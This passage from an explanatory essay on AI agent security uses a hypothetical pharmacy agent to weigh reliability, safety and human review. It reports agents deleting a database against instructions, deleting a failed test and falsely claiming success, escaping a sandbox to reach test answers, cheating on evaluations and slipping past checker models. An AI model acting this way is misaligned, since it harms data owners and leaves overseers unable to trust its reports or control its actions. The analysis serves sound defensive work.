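Safety and security practices can also conflict outright, and Menon and Vidalis list many examples. Security staff want to install a patch immediately, while safety staff want to revalidate the system first. Safety staff publish their accidents so that others can learn from them, while security staff may keep quiet about a flaw until other people have fixed it. Security staff may even let an attack continue for a while to see what the attacker is after, whereas safety staff would need to stop a hazard such as a gas leak right away.

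The hardest conflict is over whether to shut the system down. Suppose the pharmacy notices on a Friday evening that somebody has been injecting instructions into its agent. A common response to an attack is to turn the system off and restore a backup. That would protect the records but delay every repeat prescription until Monday, including the lorry driver's epilepsy tablets, which are dangerous to stop suddenly. The rule that blocks every order until a check clears it has the same weakness, because it is safe only if a late parcel is harmless. Rushby observes that some systems have no safe alternative to normal service, the classic case being aircraft flight control. The pharmacy is such a system for some of its customers.

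Menon and Vidalis suggest resolving a conflict like this in favour of one side and adding another layer of protection for the other. The pharmacy could shut the agent down, as its security staff would want, and keep a pharmacist on call over the weekend with a printed list of the patients who can't miss a dose. Somebody would have to draw up that list before the attack. A security plan that rated the agent only for confidentiality, integrity and availability might record that repeat prescriptions are urgent without recording which patients need them urgently.

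## Do failures with no attacker belong in security?

If an agent empties a file by mistake, the owner loses as much as if an attacker had emptied it. But security specialists have traditionally concentrated on attackers and left mistakes to reliability engineers, who have their own terms and list of properties.

### How reliability ended up outside security

The standard account of how the two fields fit together comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They start from dependability, which means that a system delivers service people can justifiably trust. It has five attributes, and security shares two of them:

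| Attribute | Meaning | Part of dependability? | Part of security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | Yes | Yes, for authorised actions only |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | Yes | No |
| Safety | No catastrophic consequences for users or the environment | Yes | No |
| Integrity | No improper alterations to the system | Yes | Yes, with "improper" meaning "unauthorised" |
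| Maintainability | Ability to undergo changes and repairs | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No unauthorised disclosure of information | No | Yes |

Reliability, unlike availability, concerns whether correct service continues without a break. A system that stops for one second every hour is available 99.97% of the time, but it can never finish a job that must run for two hours without interruption.

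The U.S. Code and NIST's definitions of loss differ on integrity in the same way. An authorised but mistaken edit therefore counts as a loss of integrity in dependability, but not under a narrow definition of security.

Reliability fell outside security partly for historical reasons. Dependability engineers began with faults that nobody intended and later added malicious ones. Security people began mainly with confidentiality and later paid more attention to integrity and availability. The taxonomy also lists three goals for attackers: to disrupt a service, read confidential information and modify a system improperly. These correspond exactly to the triad of availability, confidentiality and integrity. Making a service unreliable on purpose disrupts it, so security people could count that as a loss of availability and had little need for another category.

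Avižienis and colleagues say their division shows only where each field puts most of its effort, and they did not intend it as a strict border. They also describe all failures in the same way, whoever causes them. A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong state it produces inside the system, and a failure occurs when the service itself goes wrong. At the pharmacy, an ambiguous line in the agent's instructions might be the fault, a false note in its memory the error, and a parcel of the wrong tablets the failure. An attacker who planted the same note could cause the same failure.

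### Adding reliability for agents

*Personal LLM Agents* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of assistants that use people's personal data and devices, lists reliability as a security principle alongside confidentiality and integrity, in place of the usual availability.

They separate integrity from reliability by cause. Integrity fails when a malicious party manipulates what the agent does, and reliability fails when the agent makes its own mistake. Reordering a stopped tablet is an integrity failure if an injected email got the pharmacy's agent to do it, and a reliability failure if the agent misread an honest email. This distinction gives the mistaken reorder a clear category and keeps integrity from covering every failure.

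The distinction is harder to apply when an attacker exploits a mistake the agent already tends to make. Suppose the agent sometimes confuses customers who share a surname. A man named Jones could send an ordinary email about a refund, hoping to get another Jones's money. The email contains no hidden instruction, and the agent makes the same mistake it would for an honest Mr Jones, so both categories apply. A disk fault that changes a digit in a dose fits neither, because nobody manipulated the agent and the agent did nothing wrong.

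### How small errors add up

An agent's error rate matters more than a chatbot's because an agent's job has many steps. Let p be the probability that the agent gets a single step right, and n the number of steps. If the job succeeds only when every step does, and the steps are independent, then

P(job succeeds) = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 50-step job with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so about four jobs in ten go wrong. At 99.9% per step, the probability of completing the job is about 0.95. To complete 99% of such jobs, the agent could make only about one error in 5,000 steps (99.98% of steps right).

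Real steps are not independent, so results can be better or worse than the formula predicts. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, warn that a minor early error can cascade into high-impact actions. A cascade increases the damage without reducing the number of flawless jobs, since the first error has already spoiled the job. But an agent may also notice its error and fix it, which the formula doesn't account for.

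Errors also cluster, because one fault can cause several. Suppose the pharmacy's agent gets every step right for 99 customers and every step wrong for the hundredth, who writes in a dialect it handles badly. It still gets 99% of steps right, but it completes 99% of jobs instead of the 61% the formula predicts. The formula is therefore useful for showing that long jobs are risky, but it predicts any particular agent's success rate poorly.

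A related question is whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. Researchers use two measures with confusingly similar names. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 0.8 chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 0.9997, but the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is only 0.33. Pass@k is a fair measure of how useful an agent is to a mathematician looking for a proof, who can throw away four bad attempts. The pharmacy should look at pass^k because it can't undo a refund it has already paid.

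The second measure also distinguishes between agents with the same average. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has a pass^5 of 0.33, while one that always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks has a pass^5 of 0.80. The pharmacy would much prefer the consistent agent, because it could learn which tasks not to give that agent.

### What the measurements show

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, measured reliability separately from accuracy. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds and cancellations, so it is quite similar to the pharmacy. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline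 tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the rest.

Rabanser and colleagues divided reliability into four parts:

- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Each agent did every task five times.
- Robustness: whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the request, changes a data format or makes a tool fail.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right.
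- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are.

They measured consistency of results by averaging (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task. A task with five successes in five runs scores 1, and one with four successes scores only 0.36. A task with five failures also scores 1, so the average means little without the agent's accuracy.

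Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed on tasks they had completed in another run, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to do the same job.

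Newer models did get better at estimating how likely they were to be right, and the newest ones broke fewer rules, though the most common violation on τ-bench was still a wrong charge or refund. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were among the newest in the study, so its exact scores are probably out of date. Its evidence that accuracy can improve much faster than reliability is more likely to last.

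The safety score shows why a single figure for reliability can mislead. It is calculated as

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

where severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a grave one. An agent that commits minor violations on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits grave violations on 1% of tasks. The pharmacy could live with the first but probably not with the second. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters.

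*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. It recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, not only the final result, and checking whether the system can recover from a failure. It also warns that agent rankings change depending on which tasks and which judge are used. An agent's reliability score therefore depends partly on the test, so the pharmacy would do better to run its own.

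### Data lost without an attacker

In July 2025, an AI assistant from Replit, a company that makes programming software, deleted a live production database. Rabanser and colleagues note that it had been instructed not to do this.

Under the U.S. Code, the deletion was a loss of integrity because it improperly destroyed information. It was also a loss of availability for as long as the data was missing. NIST's narrower wording, "unauthorized", is harder to apply because the instructions prohibited the deletion, but the assistant evidently had the technical permission to carry it out. Whether the deletion was unauthorised therefore depends on whether authorisation is defined by the instructions or by the access controls.

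A smaller case is better documented. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for Transluce, an organisation that studies AI behaviour, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. One agent, assigned to update a set of software tests, deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests. The deletion damaged the integrity of the code, and the agent's report made the damage harder to find. Severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success occurred in about 2% of sessions, as did severe cases of agents evading monitoring. Some agents also merged code into a project's main version without authorisation.

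In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, suffered a break-in that no person had set out to commit. The main loss was confidentiality. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software, and the models were supposed to work in an isolated environment. According to *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, they got out of it and reached the test's solutions in a Hugging Face production database. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

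All three cases fit the triad, but other failures fit it less well. Rabanser and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and that a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The purchase caused a loss of money rather than data. The bad advice didn't leak, alter or delete anyone's records, and only a definition of integrity based on accuracy, such as ISO's, would cover it.

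Nobody knows how common serious accidents are. Reward Hacking in the Wild, a website with the same title as the essay on the Hugging Face case, has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions. It rated 79% of all the complaints as negligible or minor and 3.4% (121) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. According to the site, these are reports rather than verified events, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job. The figures can't give an accident rate, but they fit the pattern of many small failures and a few severe ones.

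### Reaching the goal by forbidden means

The agents that reached Hugging Face's database were looking for a way to score well on a test, and the break-in helped them do it. They weren't following an outsider's instructions, but they weren't making random errors either.

Researchers often call this reward hacking. NIST explains that developers who train models by rewarding results have to design the tasks carefully, or the models will settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word "cheating", which *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

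This could also happen at the pharmacy outside a test. Suppose a manager tells the agent to clear the backlog of complaints by Friday. The agent marks them all as resolved and reports that the backlog is gone. It had permission to edit every record, and it met the manager's target as measured. But the complaints file is now false, which is a loss of integrity, and some customers are still waiting for their tablets.

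In their 2004 taxonomy, Avižienis and colleagues distinguish mistakes from deliberate faults without malice, such as when an operator knowingly breaks a procedure without realising what damage this may do. The second category nearly fits, but it describes what people do, and it is unclear in what sense a model's action is deliberate. In some of AISI's tests, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action. In many others, the reasoning did not include that question.

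Every model that AISI checked for cheating sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than others, which led AISI to suspect that training methods matter more than ability. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model kept trying to cheat. It eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

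AISI's tests told models to hack something within limits, so they may say little about customer service. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the testing company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal reports that each model went through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats. In one, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Among the 20 models, the share of runs with cheating varied enormously:

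| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% on the same scenarios is far too large to be noise, but small differences in this table mean little, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers. The rates also depend heavily on the test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, another group that tests models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about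 80% of attempts on an early version of one programming test.

Ordinary reliability tests can miss cheating. An agent that fools the scorer every time has a pass^k of 1, a perfect reliability score. Tests of resistance to attackers can miss cheating too. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection in Gray Swan's tests, yet the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. The pharmacy would have to test for cheating separately, and check what the agent had done to the complaints as well as whether the backlog was gone.

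### Does security need an adversary?

There are good reasons to reserve the security category for attacks. Reliability figures describe ordinary conditions, but an attacker can seek out a rare fault and trigger it every time, so a security team that relied on those figures alone would be badly misled. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately exclude attacks from their measurements, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks excludes failures without an attacker.

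Security staff also have limited time. If every unreliable action were a security failure, they would be responsible for misspelt names and clumsy apologies as well as stolen medical records. A report of an intrusion could easily end up waiting in a long queue of trivial faults.

However, Avižienis and colleagues observe that attacks typically exploit software flaws that somebody introduced by accident. An attacker can likewise exploit an agent that reacts differently to different wordings. If the agent mishandles 1% of wordings, the pharmacy's customers might hardly notice, but an attacker who tries 200 unrelated wordings has about an 87% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

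The victim's loss doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The owner of a deleted database needs a backup whether a criminal or a coding assistant deleted it. The people in a pharmacy's leaked file have lost their confidentiality in both cases, although the pharmacy's duty to report the leak may differ. The definitions of security in ISO's vocabulary and the U.S. Code don't require an attacker either.

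The stronger position is that an accident belongs in security when it causes somebody to lose confidentiality, integrity or availability. That covers the deleted database, the deleted test and the solutions at Hugging Face, but not every unreliable action, so it doesn't by itself make reliability a security category. The security team still needs to know the agent's error rate, because it affects how often the pharmacy will lose data and how many openings an attacker will find.

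The security team has even more reason to deal with cheating. An agent that breaks rules to reach its goal behaves much like an employee who abuses legitimate access, and many of the same precautions work against both. The pharmacy can limit which records the agent may change, keep it away from systems it doesn't need and store the logs where it can't edit them. The pharmacy would still need these precautions if the agent's average score on ordinary tasks improved. But if the agent only miscalculates a refund by four pounds, the customer service manager can deal with it.

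## What changes when no person reviews each step?

Suppose the pharmacy's agent only drafted refunds, orders and emails, and an employee had to approve each one. The agent would still include the stopped tablet in the order and name the driver's epilepsy medicine in the email to his employer, but an alert employee would remove both errors before approving the drafts. Without that review, the order and the email take effect as soon as the software runs the tool call, so each wrong output is an incident.

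The consequences of a disclosure depend on whether anyone can reverse it. Nobody can make the haulage firm's manager forget that the driver has epilepsy. Disclosures to other companies' software can be just as permanent. If the agent pasted the driver's order into an outside chatbot to translate it, the pharmacy would depend on that company's rules to get the order deleted. Mireshghallah and Li report that Google took up to two months to delete data and kept encrypted backups for up to six months, and that xAI could not remove data from models it had already trained.

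The pharmacy can recall a wrong parcel before the van leaves, or phone the patient before she swallows the tablets, but after that the harm is physical. A deleted record is usually easier to restore if somebody kept a backup. A false note in the agent's memory is also easy to delete, but the agent may have acted on it several times by then. A reviewer who catches an early error therefore prevents the later ones too.

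The theft of an order history can't be undone either, so irreversible harm is not limited to privacy and safety. Removing review strengthens the case for including safety and reliability in another way. While a pharmacist approved every parcel, the pharmacy could treat the agent's mistakes as quality problems and rely on the pharmacist as the safety control. Once the pharmacist stops checking, those mistakes reach patients, and someone has to be responsible for preventing them.

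### The arithmetic of review

Let N be the number of actions a day, c the share that are consequential (costly or hard to undo), w the share of those that are wrong, and r the share of the wrong ones that a reviewer catches. Then

harmful actions per day = N × c × w × (1 − r)

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 5% of them are consequential, and 0.5% of those are harmful. That makes 500 consequential actions a day, including 2.5 harmful ones that take effect if nobody checks. A reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful actions leaves 0.25 a day, or one every four days, while a reviewer who catches 30% leaves 1.75 a day, or more than 600 a year.

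Good review also takes a lot of staff time. One employee would need more than eight hours to review the 500 consequential actions at a minute each. Reviewing all 10,000 would take about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and only one action in 4,000 would be harmful.

The daily average doesn't show that errors often occur together. If an update makes the agent mishandle every consequential action, a reviewer would probably notice within the first few. Without a reviewer, the agent continues until a customer or an accountant complains. If the 500 actions are spread evenly over the day, a six-hour delay means 125 wrong actions.

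### How much do agents do unreviewed?

Researchers often rank agents by how independently they can work. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, use five levels:

1. The agent follows fixed scripts and remembers nothing.
2. It has a limited memory and plans particular tasks, as voice assistants do. Prompt injection becomes a risk.
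3. It plans, acts through tools and adjusts its plan to the results. Misused tools and poisoned memory become risks.
4. It reviews its own failures and changes its strategy, which can lead to reward hacking and self-reinforcing errors.
5. It pursues lasting goals in any field and shares human values. Su and colleagues describe this level as an aspiration, and warn that such an agent might only appear to share those values.

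The pharmacy's agent is at about the third level whether or not an employee approves each refund, so a scale of ability doesn't measure how much an agent does without review. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead rank agents by the user's role, from operator to observer, which comes closer to measuring that.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best data on actual use. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper bound because Claude sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement, though some customers may have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic could not see it. Involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, which have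 more steps to check.

Nearly half of these calls came from software engineering, where people can test and reverse much of the work. A pharmacy that emails customers and posts medicines all day would have a much larger share of consequential actions than 0.8%, so the 5% used in the arithmetic is not too high.

The same study found that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. That can work for a long programming job, but it is too late to intervene once an agent has sent an email.

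By the summer, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August the company stopped asking for step-by-step approval by default on its individual and team plans, and a second model now checks each risky action instead. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans.

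Agents for the general public vary in what they ask users to approve. OpenAI launched its Dots personal agents in September 2026 and opened them to its $20-a-month plan on 2 December (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI as saying that a Dot looks for ways to help in the background, using tools that can read but not change anything. One Dot found that its user had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. For purchases, Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that users check the items and the total, then approve with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

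Meta's agent, Muse, also arrived in September. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company as saying that after agreeing on a plan with the user, Muse "advances the work on its own", filling out forms and negotiating. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) explains that a separate agent, Sentinel, helps check that Muse does nothing unapproved. One user said that Muse had negotiated a lower internet bill, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). A user who asks for a lower bill may not have approved every way of getting it, for example a two-year contract.

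### How well do people review?

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were bad, so this rate doesn't prove the users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, so they evidently read some things carefully.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with the agent in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more requests. The model that now does the checking blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

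If these rates held at the pharmacy, they would give the following results:

| Who checks | Share caught | Harmful actions per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 2.5 | 913 |
| A tester after 50 or more requests | 5% | 2.4 | 867 |
| The average tester | 13.6% | 2.2 | 788 |
| The checking model | 89% | 0.28 | 100 |

Having a person review the commands that the model let through would have helped very little. The testers rejected only six of those 116 commands, so the model and the testers together would have stopped 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the model's, they would have caught about 16. People and the model seem to have found the same commands hard, so a company can't multiply their miss rates to estimate how many commands would get past both.

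There are reasons to expect better from the pharmacy's staff. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, whereas a pharmacist could lose a licence. Anthropic also designed the study and sells the product that did well in it. But even a reviewer who caught five times as many dangerous actions as these testers would miss almost a third of them.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence, because people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

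Having a person in the process is not enough for Jenkins and colleagues either. They give four conditions for effective oversight, each of which agents make harder to meet:

- Causal power: the supervisor can intervene. At the pharmacy, the agent may have paid a refund before anyone opens the screen.
- Epistemic access: the supervisor can understand the situation. The screen may show that a repeat went out but not that the agent never looked at the new antibiotic, and another company may hold the logs.
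- Authority: the supervisor is allowed to act. A temporary assistant may see the problem and have no right to suspend the agent.
- Procedures: the supervisor knows how to escalate a problem, challenge a decision and put things right.

Jenkins and colleagues add that an agent's confident account of its work can encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though they could see it and reject it. The four conditions therefore look necessary but not sufficient, because a supervisor who meets them all can still stop paying attention.

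### What can replace approval of every step?

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend that a person approve high-impact actions beforehand, but they do not ask for approval of every action. They say designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need approval. Organisations should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies' examples of actions that need a checkpoint include system resets, deletions of critical records and data leaving the network.

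The agencies also want a request to delete logs to be quarantined until a person has reviewed it. In one of their scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs security patches to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest that several agents approve the action, and that a person also approve it when the stakes are high.

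Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That position is compatible with the agencies' advice, but the experiment is a problem for both. Reserving approval for important actions reduces the number of requests, but the testers in the experiment caught only 17% even when they were fresh. The pharmacy would also have to present each decision in a way that makes somebody think about it, perhaps by showing the pharmacist both prescriptions side by side instead of an "approve" button.

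Approval by impact is only one of the available substitutes, and they protect against different things:

| Substitute | Example at the pharmacy | Harm it mainly addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by impact and reversibility | A pharmacist approves any repeat that follows a new prescription | Safety; privacy, if it covers disclosures | Harm from actions that somebody classed as routine |
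| Spending and scope limits | No more than £500 in refunds a day, and access only to the records of the customer who wrote | Integrity, confidentiality; availability, if there is a limit on tool calls | Wrong actions below the limit |
| Delayed commitment | Orders wait until 4 p.m., and customers receive a list of what is coming | Reliability, safety | Errors that nobody spots during the delay |
| Undo | The software keeps the old version of every record | Integrity, availability | Disclosures and swallowed tablets |
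| Rules outside the model | No parcel leaves without an interaction check | Safety, integrity, confidentiality | Cases that nobody wrote a rule for |

Requiring approval according to an action's impact depends on classifying the action correctly in advance. The cholesterol tablets that injured the woman on antibiotics looked like any other repeat prescription, so an agent that requested review only for unusual orders would have sent them. A rule requiring review after any new prescription would have flagged the order. Some engineers already divide their work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one who leaves three or four coding sessions running but personally reviews anything that affects another team.

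Limits reduce the damage from an error but don't detect it. An agent with a £500 daily limit could still pay the wrong Mr Jones £20, but it could not empty the account overnight. A delay helps only if somebody uses the time to check, and the best person to do that is often the customer. The woman whose doctor had stopped a tablet would have recognised it on the list, but the woman taking the antibiotic probably would not have spotted the problem, because she didn't know that the two medicines interact.

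A rule outside the model is an ordinary program that runs before a tool call takes effect, so the agent cannot override it. The agencies recommend such rules, and also recommend that agents be unable to change their own privileges. The interaction check is a rule of this kind, as are the policies that FIDES and Progent enforce.

The checking model in Claude Code is a different sort of control, because it makes a judgement each time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an earlier version worked:

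1. Simple rules let through actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder.
2. Every other action goes to a fast filter, which answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the checker considers the same action again, this time reasoning at length.
4. If it still objects, the agent has to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks a person.

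The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its lookups. The agent therefore can't persuade the checker, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it.

The whole process still missed about nine of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, or 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The fast filter alone would have missed only 6.6%, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the whole process. For the pharmacy's 500 consequential actions a day, the filter alone would cause about 42 needless refusals and the whole process about two.

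This design suits a programmer, whose own messages are trustworthy and separate from the material the agent reads. The pharmacy's customers are strangers, and their emails contain their requests along with any instructions an attacker has planted. Without the emails, the checker would not know that a doctor had stopped the tablet, but if it read them, an injected instruction could mislead it as well as the agent.

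### Hasn't automation always run unreviewed?

Companies let software act without review long before they had language models. Nobody approves each direct debit or each order that a trading program sends. One could therefore argue that agents are just more automation and need no new security categories.

Automation without review has gone wrong before. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, set out the causes in a 2013 order. A technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that routed orders but missed the eighth, and no second technician checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an abandoned function. On the eighth server, the switch still turned on that function, and an earlier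 change had disconnected the part that signalled to it when an order was complete. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system made about four million trades.

Knight's loss involved no attacker, the system had permission to trade, and the exchanges recorded the trades correctly. The loss fits confidentiality, integrity and availability about as badly as the stopped tablet does, which supports the objection. Anyone who wants to add reliability or safety to the security categories because of agents has to accept that the gap in those categories existed before agents.

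Knight also lacked most of the substitutes for review. Its systems sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Enforcing it would have contained the loss whatever the bug was. During the crisis, staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. In Jenkins and colleagues' terms, they had the power to intervene but not the understanding or the procedures.

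The pharmacy can find out less about its agent beforehand than Knight could about its router. Knight's engineers could say exactly what the router should do with an order, which was to buy the number of shares requested and then stop. A test on the eighth server would have exposed the fault, and a correct repair would have fixed it for good. The pharmacy can't write down the right response to every email, and its agent may handle the same request differently when a customer rewords it.

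The pharmacy can still test the agent on a sample. If n test emails produce no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). To show that the agent gets fewer than one email in 10,000 wrong, the pharmacy would need about 30,000 tests without an error, each checked by somebody who knows the right answer. The result would apply only to that version of the model and to emails similar to those tested, so it would not cover the different emails an attacker would write.

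This is partly a difference of degree, since nobody can test a large conventional program completely either, and Rushby's spacecraft engineers found most of their serious faults in the specifications. But the pharmacy's agent can pay, write, dispense and edit, while Knight's router could only trade shares, so the agent can fail in many more ways. It also takes instructions from anyone who sends it an email.

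The objection is therefore right that unreviewed action is nothing new, but the testing that made it tolerable for direct debits carries over only to the controls around the agent, not to the agent itself. The pharmacy can specify and test a refund limit or an interaction check as thoroughly as any other program, and these controls will hold however strangely the agent behaves. They won't stop the agent from refunding £20 to the wrong Mr Jones, or from sending a tactful email that lets an employer guess an illness. For mistakes like those, the pharmacy has to pay for careful reviewers or decide how many it will accept in a year.

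## Would categories based on causes or losses work better?

The triad, Parker's six elements and the newer lists all name properties that a system can lose. Naming the lost property describes the harm but not what to fix. If the pharmacy's staff classify the interacting cholesterol tablets as a safety problem, they still have to find out that nobody told the agent to check for interactions. One could therefore argue against adding more properties to the list. The categories could name causes instead, or an analyst could start with the losses people want to prevent and work backwards.

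### The agencies' five categories

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies sort the risks of agents roughly by cause. Their May 2026 guidance has five categories:

| Category | What it covers | Example at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent with more access than its task needs, or an attacker using its identity | The agent can read every customer's record, not only that of the person who wrote |
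| Design and configuration | Insecure set-up, such as permissions that the software checks only at start-up | A courier's plug-in keeps its access long after anyone reviewed it |
| Behaviour | Actions that the developers did not expect, with or without an attacker | The agent marks complaints as resolved to clear the backlog |
| Structure | Faults that spread between agents, tools and outside services | A broken stock tool makes the agent retry until its budget runs out |
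| Accountability | Actions that nobody can trace, explain or see in time | The log shows that a parcel went out but not why |

In one of their scenarios, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and deal with suppliers. To save time, it gives the agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at launch. Other agents come to trust this agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert.

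The agencies classify this case as a privilege problem, but the single review at launch is a design fault, the other agents' trust is a structural problem, and the harmless-looking logs are an accountability problem. The overlap causes little trouble for an investigator, who should fix all four, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to count incidents by category.

The agencies' categories of security risk are also broad enough to include risks that need no attacker. Under behaviour, they include goal misalignment, as when an agent told to keep a server running disables security updates because they require a reboot. They put inaccurate answers under accountability, which is an odd place for them because an incorrect dose is an error whether or not anyone can trace it.

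They still advise organisations to keep AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems are software that runs on ordinary hardware and networks. The two positions are compatible, since a security department can keep its procedures and look for more causes.

### What an agent may do and what it should do

In *SoK*, a review of research on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that many different attacks have one cause, which they call the trust-authorization mismatch. An agent's permissions stay fixed while its trustworthiness changes with what it has just read. An agent allowed to read email might summarise meeting notes or collect password-reset links. Both actions are authorised, and the permission system can't tell them apart.

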